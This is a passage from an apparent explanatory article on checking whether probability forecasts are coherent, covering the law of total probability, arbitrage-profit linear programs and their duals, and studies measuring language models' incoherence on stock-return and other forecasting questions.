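The expected evidence check is an instance of the *law of total probability*. If exactly one of several cases must hold, the probability of an event equals the average of its probabilities in each case, weighted by how likely the cases are. Two studies from 2026 tested whether recent models follow this law, though neither used forecasts of real events.

In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* (2026), Wolf and colleagues repeatedly split a population into smaller groups, asked models for an estimate for each group, and combined the results. If a model estimates that 60% of people under 40 and 30% of older people hold some opinion, and the two groups are the same size, its estimate for the whole population should be 45%. Wolf and colleagues found widespread violations of this rule among leading models. When models answered in the role of particular kinds of people,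 the combined estimates often matched human data better than the direct estimate for everyone, a pattern they call the "macro fallacy". *Same Place, Different Answer* (2026) describes a similar failure in geography, where models' estimates for small areas don't add up to their estimates for larger ones.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models that were current in October 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model answered every question in a separate call. The cases were invented, and the prompt contained all the evidence. In one of them, three sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close, and each source may be careful or careless. The model has to estimate the chance that the plant closes, the chance that one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful, and the chance of closure if the newspaper is careful and if it is careless.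 The correct answers are 30.7%, 25.8%, 11.4% and 37.4%, and they fit together:

$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307.$$

All seven models did well on the simplest check. When they gave probabilities for a complete set of alternatives, the median sum was within 2 percentage points of 100%. Their results varied more on the law of total probability. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answer differed from the one implied by their other answers by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 points. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, the average difference was equivalent to about 9 points for a forecast near 50%. Haiku did worst when an event required several statements to be true and the prompt described the evidence only in words. Its average discrepancy in those cases was as large as the difference between 50% and 69%.

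Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate random variation from persistent contradictions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average discrepancy, but GLM's discrepancies mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of the problem. Gemini's tended to persist in all three wordings. Potash did not detect any effect of longer reasoning on coherence. DeepSeek V4-Pro produced about 16,900 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning per answer and was no more coherent than GPT-6.1 Sol, which produced 400.

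The macro fallacy did not appear in these cases. For every model, the answer assembled from parts was closer to the truth than the direct answer less than half the time.

### Why some forecasters rarely fail

FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, reports a much better record in *The best forecasters agree with themselves*. It says that simple checks such as negation and implication catch only very bad forecasters, and that frontier agents "rarely fail them outright." The company gives no failure rates to support this. It uses its own measure to look for forecasts that are logically consistent but implausible.

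The word "outright" may explain part of the difference. A forecaster could be right on average but have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in each answer. If it gave an event and its negation about 50% each, rounded to the nearest percent, the sum would have a standard deviation of about 7 points. This forecaster would fail about 94% of negation pairs under the zero-tolerance rule of Filbry and colleagues, roughly one in six under the arbitrage threshold, and fewer than one in 200 under the 2023 threshold. Even two thresholds designed to match can give different failure rates. On the 2028 questions, GPT-4o failed 65% of the double conditional groups by the arbitrage metric and 89% by the frequentist metric.

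But Gemini's 35% and 88% on Taiwan would fail even a tolerant threshold. The choice of models probably matters, since FutureSearch's agents run on models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are much stronger than the three Filbry and colleagues tested. Potash's results also suggest that recent models have little trouble with simple sums, even when the questions are asked in separate calls.

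The agents also do far more work on each question, reading dozens of web pages over several minutes at a cost of about a dollar per forecast. Two runs on related questions may find the same polls or prices, which would keep their answers close together. This explanation is plausible, but FutureSearch did not test it by running the same models without research. There is also some evidence against it from Kotawala (2026), which studied systems that assemble their answers from several model calls. In one example, the probabilities of four alternatives, exactly one of which must occur, add up to 250%. Letting the models retrieve information did not fix such contradictions, nor did telling them about the alternatives or having another model combine the answers.

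Finally, FutureSearch's questions resolve within weeks or months, whereas many of the others concern events years away. Implication, one of the two checks FutureSearch mentions, is also among the easiest to pass. Even GPT-4o failed only 7% of the consequence groups, compared with 49% of the negation pairs. A forecaster may also rarely fail simple checks because few of them apply to the questions it was asked, as with the three questions about the rate cut, the minister and the election. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on stock returns and avoided this limitation by using a linear program instead of fixed checks.

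## One linear program for any set of questions

A *linear program* maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. Standard software can solve one with thousands of unknowns. Coherence can be checked this way because the unknowns are the weights on each possible world, and the probability of an event is the sum of the weights on the worlds where it happens. According to *Direct Algorithms for Checking Coherence and Making Inferences from Conditional Probability Assessments* (Walley, Pelessoni and Vicig, 2004), George Boole first posed the problem in 1854 and solved part of it with algebra.

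### Writing the questions as a matrix

The first step is to list the possible worlds and record the answer to each question in each world. For the three questions about the rate cut (A), the finance minister (B) and the early election (C), there are eight worlds. Each column below is one world, and its heading lists the events that happen in it. A 1 means the answer is "yes".

| Question | ABC | AB | AC | A | BC | B | C | none | Stated probability |
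|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| not A, or C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| B or C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.35 |

Call the block of zeros and ones $M$, so that $M_{ij}$ is the answer to question $i$ in world $j$. The stated probabilities $p_i$ are coherent if there are weights $w_j$ with

$$\sum_j M_{ij}\,w_j = p_i \ \text{ for every question } i, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1, \qquad w_j \ge 0.$$

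A new question adds a row, and also adds columns if it mentions a new event. Columns with identical answers can be merged. In the worlds ABC, AC, BC and B, all three answers are "yes", so one column can replace those four, leaving five columns in total.

### Finding the best bets

The equations give only a yes or a no. To measure how badly a set of answers fails, Andrews turns to the trader who bets against the forecaster. With stakes $b_i$, negative for selling, the trader's profit in world $j$ is $\sum_i b_i (M_{ij} - p_i)$. To keep this profit finite, Andrews limits the total stakes to 1:

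$$\max_{b}\ \min_{j}\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i |b_i| \le 1.$$

Andrews and Sarkar call the result the *arbitrage profit*. It is the largest profit a trader can guarantee per unit staked, where one unit is a contract that pays $1. It is zero for coherent answers, since the trader can do no better than not betting.

The minimum and the absolute values are not linear, but a standard trick removes them. Let $t$ be the guaranteed profit, and give each question two nonnegative unknowns, the amount bought $b_i^+$ and the amount sold $b_i^-$. The computer then maximizes $t$ subject to

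$$\sum_i (b_i^+ - b_i^-)(M_{ij} - p_i) \ge t \ \text{ for every world } j, \qquad \sum_i (b_i^+ + b_i^-) \le 1.$$

The three-question example is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose that "A or B" and "not A, or C" are both true. If the central bank cuts its rate, "not A, or C" can be true only if there is an early election. If it doesn't, "A or B" can be true only if the minister leaves. One of the two must therefore happen, so "B or C" is true as well. This gives a limit on the probabilities:

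$$P(A \text{ or } B) + P(\text{not } A, \text{ or } C) - P(B \text{ or } C) \le 1.$$

The stated probabilities give 0.80 + 0.70 − 0.35 = 1.15, so the three answers are incoherent.

To profit from this, the trader sells a third of a contract on "A or B" and a third on "not A, or C", and buys a third on "B or C". The two sales bring in 50 cents and the purchase costs just under 12, which leaves about 38 cents. In six of the eight worlds, the trader then pays out a net 33 cents and keeps 5. In the other two, where only A and B are true or only C is true, the payments cancel and the trader keeps all 38. The guaranteed profit is the smaller amount, 0.05.

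The linear program finds this conflict from the three answers alone. The fixed checks would also have found it if the forecaster had answered a fourth question, whether "A or B" and "not A, or C" are both true. The "and" check requires an answer of at least 0.50, because 0.80 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.50. The consequence check allows at most 0.35, because the two statements together imply "B or C", so no answer can pass both checks.

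### The smallest correction

Every linear program has a partner, called its *dual*, with the same optimal value. Here the dual asks how far the answers are from being coherent. It looks for the weights whose implied probabilities come closest to the stated ones, and judges closeness by the answer that has to change most:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_i\ \Big|\sum_j M_{ij}\,w_j - p_i\Big|.$$

In the example, lowering 0.80 to 0.75, lowering 0.70 to 0.65 and raising 0.35 to 0.40 makes the answers coherent. The new numbers match a weight of 0.40 on the worlds where all three answers are "yes", 0.35 on the world with only a rate cut and 0.25 on the world where nothing happens. No smaller correction is enough, because the answers exceed the limit by 0.15 in total and so at least one of the three has to move by 0.05 or more.

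The profit and the correction are both 0.05. To see why they always agree, write $m_i$ for the probability that the weights imply for question $i$. For any bets within the limit and any weights,

$$\min_j \sum_i b_i (M_{ij} - p_i)\ \le\ \sum_i b_i (m_i - p_i)\ \le\ \max_i |m_i - p_i|.$$

The expression in the middle is the trader's average profit when the worlds have probabilities $w_j$. The profit in the worst world can't exceed this average, and the average can't exceed the largest gap between an implied and a stated probability, because the stakes add up to at most 1. So no set of bets can guarantee more than the size of any successful correction. In the example, a correction of 0.05 exists, so no bets can guarantee more than the 5 cents the trader already earns.

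For the general case, Andrews and Sarkar treat the problem as a game between a trader who picks the bets and an opponent who picks the weights:

$$\max_b \min_j \sum_i b_i (M_{ij} - p_i) = \max_b \min_w \sum_i b_i (m_i - p_i) = \min_w \max_b \sum_i b_i (m_i - p_i) = \min_w \max_i |m_i - p_i|.$$

The first step holds because an opponent who knows the bets can put all the weight on the trader's worst world. The middle step follows from the minimax theorem of game theory, under which the order of play doesn't matter if the payoff is linear in each player's choice and both sets of choices are bounded, closed and convex (any mixture of two allowed choices is also allowed). The last step holds because a trader who knows the weights does best by staking everything on the answer with the largest gap.

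The dual lets us read the arbitrage profit in percentage points. Whatever the correct probabilities are, they are coherent, so a profit of 0.05 means that at least one answer is off by 5 points or more. The dual also limits how much incoherence rounding can cause. If a coherent forecaster rounds to the nearest percent, no answer moves by more than half a point, so the profit can't exceed 0.005. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, which lowers this limit to 0.00005.

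### Which answers conflict

The winning bets also show which questions are involved in the incoherence. If the forecaster had also given a 10% chance that A, B and C all happen, the best bets would put no money on this question, because the correction above is already consistent with that 10% and betting on the question would take money away from the other three.

The linear program is useful for finding inconsistent forecasts in a larger set of questions. Andrews and Sarkar describe a model that answered 14 questions about a stock's next-day return, measured in standard deviations. It gave a 40.00% chance of a return between −1 and 0, a 38.33% chance of one between 0 and 1, and an 81.67% chance of one between −1 and 1. The last number should be the sum of the other two, which is 78.33%. The program bought a third of a contract on each of the two narrow ranges, sold a third of a contract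 on the wide one, and made no trades on the other eleven questions. The profit was 0.011 whatever the return turned out to be.

The bets can't show which of the conflicting answers is wrong. In the example with A, B and C, raising "B or C" to 0.50 would restore coherence, and so would lowering "A or B" to 0.65 or "not A, or C" to 0.55. A similar result holds for *calibration*, which requires that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) proves that the answers to any single question whose outcome isn't already certain could be perfectly calibrated, with all the error in the answers to the related questions.

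Adding questions cannot lower the arbitrage profit, since the trader can ignore them. Two forecasters' profits are therefore comparable only if they answered the same questions. The profit also reflects only the worst conflict. A forecaster that gives an event 50% and its negation 60% allows a profit of 0.05. If it makes the same mistake on a second, unrelated pair, the profit is still 0.05, because splitting the stakes between the two pairs doesn't increase it.

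### Other ways to limit the stakes

Capping total stakes is one of several ways to scale the guaranteed profit. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, measured the severity of a Dutch book by dividing its guaranteed profit by the money that one side has to put up. One version used the bookmaker's money and another used the gambler's. In later papers they also divided by the total stake, as the linear program above does, and by the largest single stake.

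The choice can change which answers the bets single out. In one of their examples, a bookmaker gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 to three events of which exactly one must happen. A gambler who sells contracts on the two likelier events puts up 40 and 30 cents and is sure to gain at least 30 cents, a return of 3/7. Selling the third contract as well would raise the sure gain to 50 cents, but the gambler would have to put up $1.50, so the return would fall to 1/3. The best strategy by return on the money put up therefore leaves out the third event. Per unit of total stake, selling all three is better, earning 0.167 instead of 0.15.

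If the trader may stake up to 1 on *each* question, the guaranteed profit equals the smallest total change to the forecasts that restores coherence. Kato derives a weighted form of this identity and credits it to De Bona and Finger (2015). In the example with A, B and C, the total change is 0.15. Under this rule, a second incoherent pair raises the score, so the forecaster that twice gives 50% and 60% scores 0.20 instead of 0.10. But scores also tend to grow with the number of questions, which makes them harder to interpret as the size of an error.

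### Comparison with the logarithmic metric

The logarithmic arbitrage metric of Paleka and colleagues limits the trader differently, by having prices move with every trade. For unconditional questions, it is also a distance from the same set of coherent answers.

*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) describes the shape of the set of coherent answers. Each list of answers is a point, with one coordinate per question. The coherent points form a solid with flat faces whose corners are the columns of the matrix, and each face corresponds to a bet that a coherent forecaster can't be certain to lose. For the questions about A, B and C, the solid is a pyramid, and its five faces are all the constraints that coherence places on the three answers. Three faces keep each answer from exceeding 1. A fourth requires the answers to "A or B" and "not A, or C" to add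 up to at least 1, because at least one of those statements is always true. The fifth is the limit that the forecaster broke.

Hess and Levine measure the distance to this set with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For a yes/no question with a coherent probability $m$ and a stated probability $p$, it is

$$D(m, p) = m\log\frac{m}{p} + (1-m)\log\frac{1-m}{1-p}.$$

This divergence is the average advantage, in logarithmic score, of a forecaster who says $m$ over one who says $p$, if $m$ is correct. The distance is the smallest possible sum of these divergences over all the questions, and it equals the logarithmic arbitrage metric. One half of the argument is a theorem of Predd and colleagues that Hess and Levine restate. If a forecaster replaces its answers with the nearest coherent ones, its total score improves by at least the distance in every world. The trader's profit equals this improvement,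 so the trader can guarantee a profit of at least the distance.

The trader can't guarantee a profit larger than the distance. Some weighting of the worlds produces the nearest coherent answers. Under that weighting, the trader's average profit is the distance minus the divergence between those answers and the prices the trader chooses. A divergence is never negative, so the average profit is at most the distance, and the profit in the worst world is at most the average.

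The two metrics can still rank forecasts very differently, as three sets of answers with the same arbitrage profit show:

| Stated probabilities | Arbitrage profit | Nearest by largest change | Logarithmic metric | Nearest by summed divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event 0.50, negation 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.010 | 0.45, 0.55 |
| "A or B" 0.80; "not A, or C" 0.70; "B or C" 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.75, 0.65, 0.40 | 0.018 | 0.76, 0.65, 0.41 |
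| Event 0.89, negation 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.94, 0.06 | 0.057 | 0.97, 0.03 |

The answers about A, B and C score higher on the logarithmic metric than the pair at 50% and 60% because the metric adds up the changes, and three of these answers have to move by about 5 points each, compared with two in the pair. The answers about A, B and C would fail the threshold of 0.01 that Paleka and colleagues used. The pair at 89% and 1% scores higher still because the logarithmic metric is more sensitive near 0 and 1, whereas the arbitrage profit is no larger for a move from 1% to 6% than for one from 60% to 55%.

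For questions about rare events, then, the logarithmic metric is the more informative of the two, but it is also fragile. Suppose a forecaster thinks 250 candidates for a job are equally likely to get it, and rounds each 0.4% chance to the nearest percent. Every answer is then zero, and since one candidate must get the job, the logarithmic metric is infinite. The arbitrage profit is 0.004, because adding 0.4 percentage points to each answer makes them coherent.

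### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast enters the linear program as a bet that is off if its condition fails, a device that Schervish and colleagues trace to de Finetti. If the forecaster gives *F* a probability of $c$ on condition that *E* happens, a trader who buys one contract gains $1-c$ if both happen, loses $c$ if *E* happens without *F*, and gets the money back if *E* does not happen. These three numbers replace $M_{ij} - p_i$ in that question's row. The profit is still a weighted sum of the stakes, so the same program works. In the dual, the forecast becomes the condition

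$$P(E \text{ and } F) = c\,P(E),$$

which is linear in the weights because $c$ is a fixed number.

The forecaster in the earlier example gives *E* 50%, *F* given *E* 60%, and both together 20%. The best bets are to sell 0.23 of a contract on *E*, sell 0.38 on *F* given *E* and buy 0.38 on both together, which earns 3.8 cents in every world. The corrected probabilities are about 46% for *E* and 24% for both, which implies about 52% for *F* given *E*. This is 8.3 points below the original conditional forecast, a larger change than the 3.8-cent profit. An error in a conditional forecast costs the forecaster money only when the condition comes true, so the program multiplies the error by the probability of the condition, and 46% of 8.3 points is 3.8.

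This causes a problem when the condition might have a probability of zero. Walley and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that assigns 0.6 to *A* given *B* and 0.5 to "not *A*" given *B*. The two forecasts contradict each other, but if *B* doesn't happen, the bets are called off and nobody loses anything. There is therefore no sure loss, and the program returns zero. The dual reaches the same result by giving *B* no weight, which turns both constraints into 0 = 0. This can happen even if the forecaster never called *B* impossible, as long as nobody asked for the probability of *B*. The logarithmic metric has the same problem, but the fixed checks with conditional questions largely avoid it, because their groups also ask for the probability of the condition.

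Walley and colleagues therefore look for a *uniform loss*, a set of bets that costs the forecaster money whenever at least one of them goes ahead. Their simpler method gives the forecaster a tiny discount on every bet that goes ahead, then checks whether the trader can still find bets that never lose money. Here the trader can do so by selling both contracts. If *B* happens, the trader collects $1.10 minus the two discounts and pays out $1. Otherwise, no money changes hands.

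This takes one linear program, and discounts between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-10}$ worked in the realistic cases tested. But one constructed set of six forecasts, none with more than four decimal places, has an inconsistency that shows up at a discount of $10^{-8}$ and not at $10^{-7}$. A second method gives a guaranteed answer. It solves a series of linear programs, at most two per forecast, and after each one drops the forecasts that can't be part of a uniform loss. If the other answers force every condition to have a positive probability, the ordinary search for a sure loss is enough.

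### Using the program on language models

Andrews proposed this test for language models in *Revealed Rationality* (first version February 2026). The paper's broader argument is about representation theorems, such as de Finetti's, which state that behavior satisfies certain axioms exactly when some well-defined objective or belief could explain it. Andrews also uses similar theorems to test whether any preferences could explain a model's spending choices and its investments under uncertainty.

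For probabilities, Andrews suggests starting from the worlds and building the questions out of them. In one world, for example, it might rain tomorrow in Boston but not in New York, with at least an hour of sun in Boston. The answer to each question is yes in some of these worlds, so the matrix is known before the model answers anything. For questions that users or prediction markets wrote, somebody has to work out which combinations of answers are possible, and the list can be very long.

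Andrews recommends giving the model the same role, such as weather forecaster, throughout a batch of questions, because it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree. Different answers to two wordings of the same question do count as incoherence. A second model could write new questions that target the weaknesses it found in earlier answers.

Andrews also proposes using the arbitrage profit in training as a penalty on incoherent answers, which it suits because it changes continuously with the answers. The paper reports no experiments with the program. Andrews and Sarkar ran the first large test. They chose stock returns partly because the logical relations between ranges of returns, and between combinations of those ranges, are known in advance.

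## Incoherence found by the linear program in stock-return forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar used the linear program to test 15 language models on questions about stock returns, and collected 365,100 answers. The questions resemble prediction-market contracts that pay a fixed amount if a price ends in a certain range.

### Fourteen questions about one return

Each set of questions concerns one stock on one trading day, or a *stock-day*. The researchers drew 50 dates at random between August 15 and December 23, 2025, and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 stock-days. They ran most of their experiments on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released on August 5, 2025, and chose dates after its release so that its training data couldn't have included the returns it had to predict.

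The prompt lists the stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. The researchers divided each return by the standard deviation of all 60, so a value of −1 means a loss of one standard deviation. They split this scale into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. Each question asks for the probability that the next day's return will fall in one, two or three of these ranges. That makes 14 questions, with four about one range, six about two and four about three.

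A coherent forecaster can choose only three of the 14 answers freely. The probabilities of the four single ranges must add up to 100%, so three of them determine the fourth, and every other answer is a sum of these probabilities.

The model received each question in a new session, always with the same 60 returns and the same instruction to act as a probabilistic forecaster, and had to answer to four decimal places. The researchers asked all 14 questions five times for every stock-day, ran the linear program on each set of 14 answers, and averaged the five profits.

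For GPT-OSS-120B, the average arbitrage profit was 0.0021 per unit staked, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0015 to 0.0027. So on average, making the 14 answers coherent would require moving at least one of them by 0.2 percentage points. Rounding to four decimal places can explain at most 0.00005 of this profit. The profit varied a lot between stock-days, reaching 0.001 on 48 of the 100, 0.005 on 15 and 0.01 on 6.

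Counting errors may cause much of the incoherence. In the paper's worked example, the model gave probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33% for two neighboring ranges but 81.67% for the two combined. The prompt contained 60 past returns, and these percentages match 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. The model seems to have counted how many past returns fell in each range and used the share as its forecast. But 24 and 23 add up to 47, not 49, so at least one count was wrong.

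Even if a model overcounts just one event by a single return and gets the other 13 right, its probabilities for that event and its complement add up to 61/60, and the trader can guarantee a profit of 1/120, or 0.0083. One such error in every four rounds of 14 questions would produce the average of 0.0021. Andrews and Sarkar did not test this explanation, but it fits several of their other results.

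### Differences between models

The researchers put the same 14 questions to 14 other models, once per stock-day. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average profit of 0.199, almost a hundred times that of GPT-OSS-120B. A forecaster that gives both an event and its negation a 70% chance allows a profit of 0.2, so Mistral's contradictions were about that large on an average stock-day.

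The other 13 models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and three versions of GPT-5.6, fell in between. For 101 of the 105 pairs of models, the difference in profit was too large to attribute to chance. The models differed much less in accuracy, although the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from August 2025, was more coherent than newer and more capable models. Memorization can't explain its lead, because several of the other models have later training data that might include some of the returns, which would have made them look more coherent. The task and the settings may matter more. The researchers left each model on its provider's default reasoning setting, so some models may have worked through the 60 returns more carefully than others. They had also chosen GPT-OSS-120B as their main model partly because early tests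 on other data suggested that it was unusually coherent.

About 95% of the answers in the study come from GPT-OSS-120B, including all those in the experiments below. Andrews and Sarkar point out that the ranking of the models might change under other prompts. Their results are also limited to stock returns, where a model can calculate an answer from a column of numbers in the prompt. Questions about an election or a war don't come with a similar set of numbers to count.

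### Questions that link two stocks or several days

In one experiment, the prompt showed the past returns of two stocks, A and B. The model answered the usual 14 questions about each stock and 16 questions about both, such as whether A's return would be below −1 and B's at least 1 on the same day. It again answered each question in a separate session.

The answers about a single stock were less coherent than in the original experiment, which suggests that the extra column of returns reduced coherence. Testing the 28 single-stock answers together gives the larger of the two stocks' profits, because any return on A is compatible with any return on B. Adding the 16 questions about both stocks raised the average profit by 0.0024, which is more than the whole profit in the original experiment.

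The researchers also asked about the same stock over two, three and four days. Going from one day to four raises the number of possible worlds from 4 to 256 and the number of questions from 14 to 248. Some questions link the days, such as whether the return will be positive on both day 1 and day 3. At each horizon, adding the linking questions raised the profit. Comparisons between horizons are less reliable because the introduction to the prompt mentions how many days the forecast covers, which seems to affect even the answers about day 1. Those answers were more coherent when the introduction mentioned three days than when it mentioned two.

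Since extra questions can only raise the arbitrage profit, some of these increases could simply reflect the larger number of questions. To rule this out, Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight questions that differ only in how closely the questions are related:

| | Linked set | Dispersed set |
|---|---|---|
| Four questions about stock A | A in each of the four ranges | A in each of the four ranges |
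| Four questions about both stocks | A below −1, combined with each of the four ranges for B | each range for A, combined with a different range for B |
| Equations the answers must satisfy | the answers about A add up to 100%; the answers about both stocks add up to the answer for "A below −1" | the answers about A add up to 100% |

The table shows one version of each set, but the researchers averaged over eight. The profit was 0.001 higher for the linked sets. In a similar comparison for returns on two days, it was 0.0021 higher.

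The same errors were easier to detect when one more equation connected the answers, so a low profit on a scattered set of questions may reflect a lack of connections between them. The difference does not mean that the model answered the linked questions worse, because it answered every question in a separate session, with no indication of which set the question would end up in.

Scores are easier to compare when the events have the same structure. The researchers also asked the 14 questions about a single day's return two, five and ten years in the future, given that the stock was still listed. The average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, about four times the profit for the next day. Since the profit didn't rise between two and ten years, the longer time horizon alone probably doesn't explain the increase. The prompt for these questions was longer and more complicated, with instructions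 about anniversaries and delisted companies, which may have made a consistent method harder to follow.

### How the prompt affects coherence

The next experiments kept the 14 questions about the next day and changed how the researchers asked them or processed the answers.

| Change | Arbitrage profit compared with the original experiment |
|---|---|
| State how many of the 60 returns fell in each range | lower |
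| Tell the model to count the returns in each range, then apply judgment | much higher |
| Name the company | slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline about it | much higher |
| Add an irrelevant personal remark | higher for most remarks, up to about ten times |
| Average the answers from up to five runs | slightly lower |
| Ask about an event and its complement together | lower |
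| Ask about two less closely related events together | higher |
| Ask all 14 questions together | close to zero |

The first two changes direct the model to the same information but have opposite effects, which makes sense if the model's errors come mostly from counting. When the prompt states the frequencies, the model only needs to add up the ranges in the question. When the prompt tells the model to count first, it has to count again in every session and can make a different mistake each time. The instruction to apply judgment afterwards adds a second source of error, because the model may adjust its estimate by 3 points for one question and by 5 for its complement.

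News headlines may have a similar effect. Good news can justify raising the chance of a large gain, but a coherent forecaster then has to lower the combined chance of the other outcomes by the same amount. A model that sees one question at a time has to work out the whole adjustment in each session. More information could therefore improve individual forecasts while making them less coherent with each other.

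The irrelevant remarks came in a note from the person requesting the forecast. In one version, the requester mentioned having had coffee that morning, and in another wrote, "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." In others, the requester expressed optimism or fear about the stock, or mentioned having savings invested in the company. All of these remarks increased incoherence. The two largest increases came from the optimistic note and from one in which the requester admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%.

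An optimistic investor might know something about the company, so the forecasts could reasonably change, but Andrews and Sarkar point out that the new forecasts should still be coherent. The gut feeling of 70% could easily make them incoherent, because the same note accompanied all 14 questions, including questions about events that exclude each other. Suppose the note pulled every answer just 5% of the way toward 70%, so that a forecast of 40% became 41.5%. The forecasts for the four single ranges would then add up to 109%. By selling a quarter of a contract on each range, a trader could guarantee a profit of 0.0225, more than ten times the average without the note. This is only an illustration, but it shows that a shift too small to notice in any one answer can produce an increase as large as the one the researchers found.

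Real users often make similar remarks about their plans, worries and guesses when they ask for a forecast. Two users who ask related questions may therefore get contradictory answers partly because they described themselves differently. The experiment did not test this directly, since all 14 questions in a set carried the same note.

### Averaging repeated answers

Averaging the forecasts from several runs can't make the arbitrage profit larger than the average profit of the individual runs. Each run has a nearest set of coherent answers, and the average of these sets is also coherent, so the averaged forecasts are no further from coherence than the runs are on average. They can be much closer. For example, if a forecaster gives an event 52% in one run and 48% in another, and gives its negation 50% both times, each run is incoherent but the averages add up to 100%.

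For GPT-OSS-120B, averaging up to five runs helped only a little. The model gave the same answer to four decimal places in all five runs on 95% of the questions, so there was little random variation to remove. Such agreement would be surprising if the answers were guesses, but less so if they were based on a count out of 60. The small effect of averaging also implies that most of the model's mistakes repeat from run to run.

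Other forecasters vary more from run to run. Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of a system that uses GPT-5.1 and searches the web. This reduced their measure of inconsistent sums by 42% and their measure of forecasts in the wrong order by 53%. The system's searches may find different articles on each run, which would add random variation that averaging can reduce.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found persistent contradictions on factual questions. They measured a model's confidence by how often its answers agreed when they asked the same question repeatedly. On 31% of a set of two-step questions, a model was more confident about the whole question than about the second step alone, even though they had supplied the correct answer to the first step. This fails the consequence check, because answering the whole question correctly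 requires answering the second step correctly. When they increased the number of samples from 4 to 16 in a test of six models, confidence matched accuracy better, but the gap between two wordings of the same question grew by 16%. They conclude that sampling noise does not explain the contradictions.

### Asking questions separately or together

GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly coherent when it saw all 14 questions at once, and the remaining profit was about as small as rounding would produce. Given the full list, the model can estimate the four single ranges and get the other ten answers by addition. If it miscounts one range, the same error goes into every sum that includes that range, so the answers remain consistent with each other.

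Asking several questions at once is not enough to reduce incoherence. Incoherence fell when each event was paired with its complement, but rose when the 14 questions were split into seven pairs in which the events were not complements and neither implied the other. When an event is paired with its complement, the model can use the rule that the two answers should add up to 100%. No such rule applies to two events that merely overlap, so the second question may only be a distraction.

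These results support Filbry and colleagues' explanation for their single-chat results, which is that models lack a shared record across conversations. The stock experiment makes a stronger case for this because the model never had different evidence for different questions. All the sessions for a stock-day contained the same 60 returns and the same instructions. The answers were also nearly identical across runs, so random variation is an unlikely cause of the incoherence.

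Answers from separate sessions should be coherent with one another, even if the sessions are like separate forecasters, who have no obligation to agree. Matta and colleagues reason that the questions are about the same world however they are divided among conversations, so the answers have to fit one distribution over its possible states if they are to serve as probabilities. A simpler, practical reason is that someone who uses several of the answers to make a decision needs them to be compatible, wherever they came from.

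Still, more coherent answers are not necessarily better forecasts. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) showed language models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its height at other places, either one at a time or all in one response. When a model answered all at once, each value depended on the ones before it. The resulting curves were more internally coherent, but they fit the original points less well and were less likely to have the type of shape the prompt described. Lei and Cooper attribute this to errors that carry over from one value to the next. They asked for answers without step-by-step reasoning, so the problem may be smaller for models that reason first, as GPT-OSS-120B does. But an early mistake could affect a whole list of probabilities in the same way, and a coherence test would not detect it.

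Asking everything together also requires knowing all the questions in advance, which is rarely possible when they come from different users. Filbry and colleagues suggest that a system could instead keep an explicit record of its current probabilities and carry it between conversations. Andrews and Sarkar favor training that rewards a model for the coherence of a whole group of answers, hoping it learns to consider related events even when a user asks about only one. Both ideas apply only to future forecasts, but the separate answers already in a log may still limit what the forecaster could coherently have said about a question nobody asked.

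## Natural extension: what the answered questions imply about the others

Suppose the forecaster had answered only two of the questions about the rate cut (A), the finance minister (B) and the early election (C). It gave 0.80 to "A or B" and 0.70 to "not A, or C", and nobody asked it about "B or C". The two answers are coherent, but they limit which probabilities it could coherently have given to "B or C".

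The answer of 0.80 to "A or B" leaves a probability of 0.20 for no rate cut and no departure. The answer of 0.70 to "not A, or C" leaves 0.30 for a rate cut without an early election. These two outcomes exclude each other, so the remaining 0.50 is the probability that "A or B" and "not A, or C" are both true. Whenever both are true, "B or C" is also true, so the forecaster has to give it at least 0.50. Its probability could be as high as 1, because an early election is possible in the first outcome and the minister's departure is possible in the second. The probability of A must be between 0.30 and 0.80, because the bank cuts its rate in the second outcome, doesn't cut it in the first, and could cut it in any part of the remaining 0.50.

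*Natural extension* is the general form of this calculation. It gives the tightest lower and upper bounds that the stated probabilities imply for another question.

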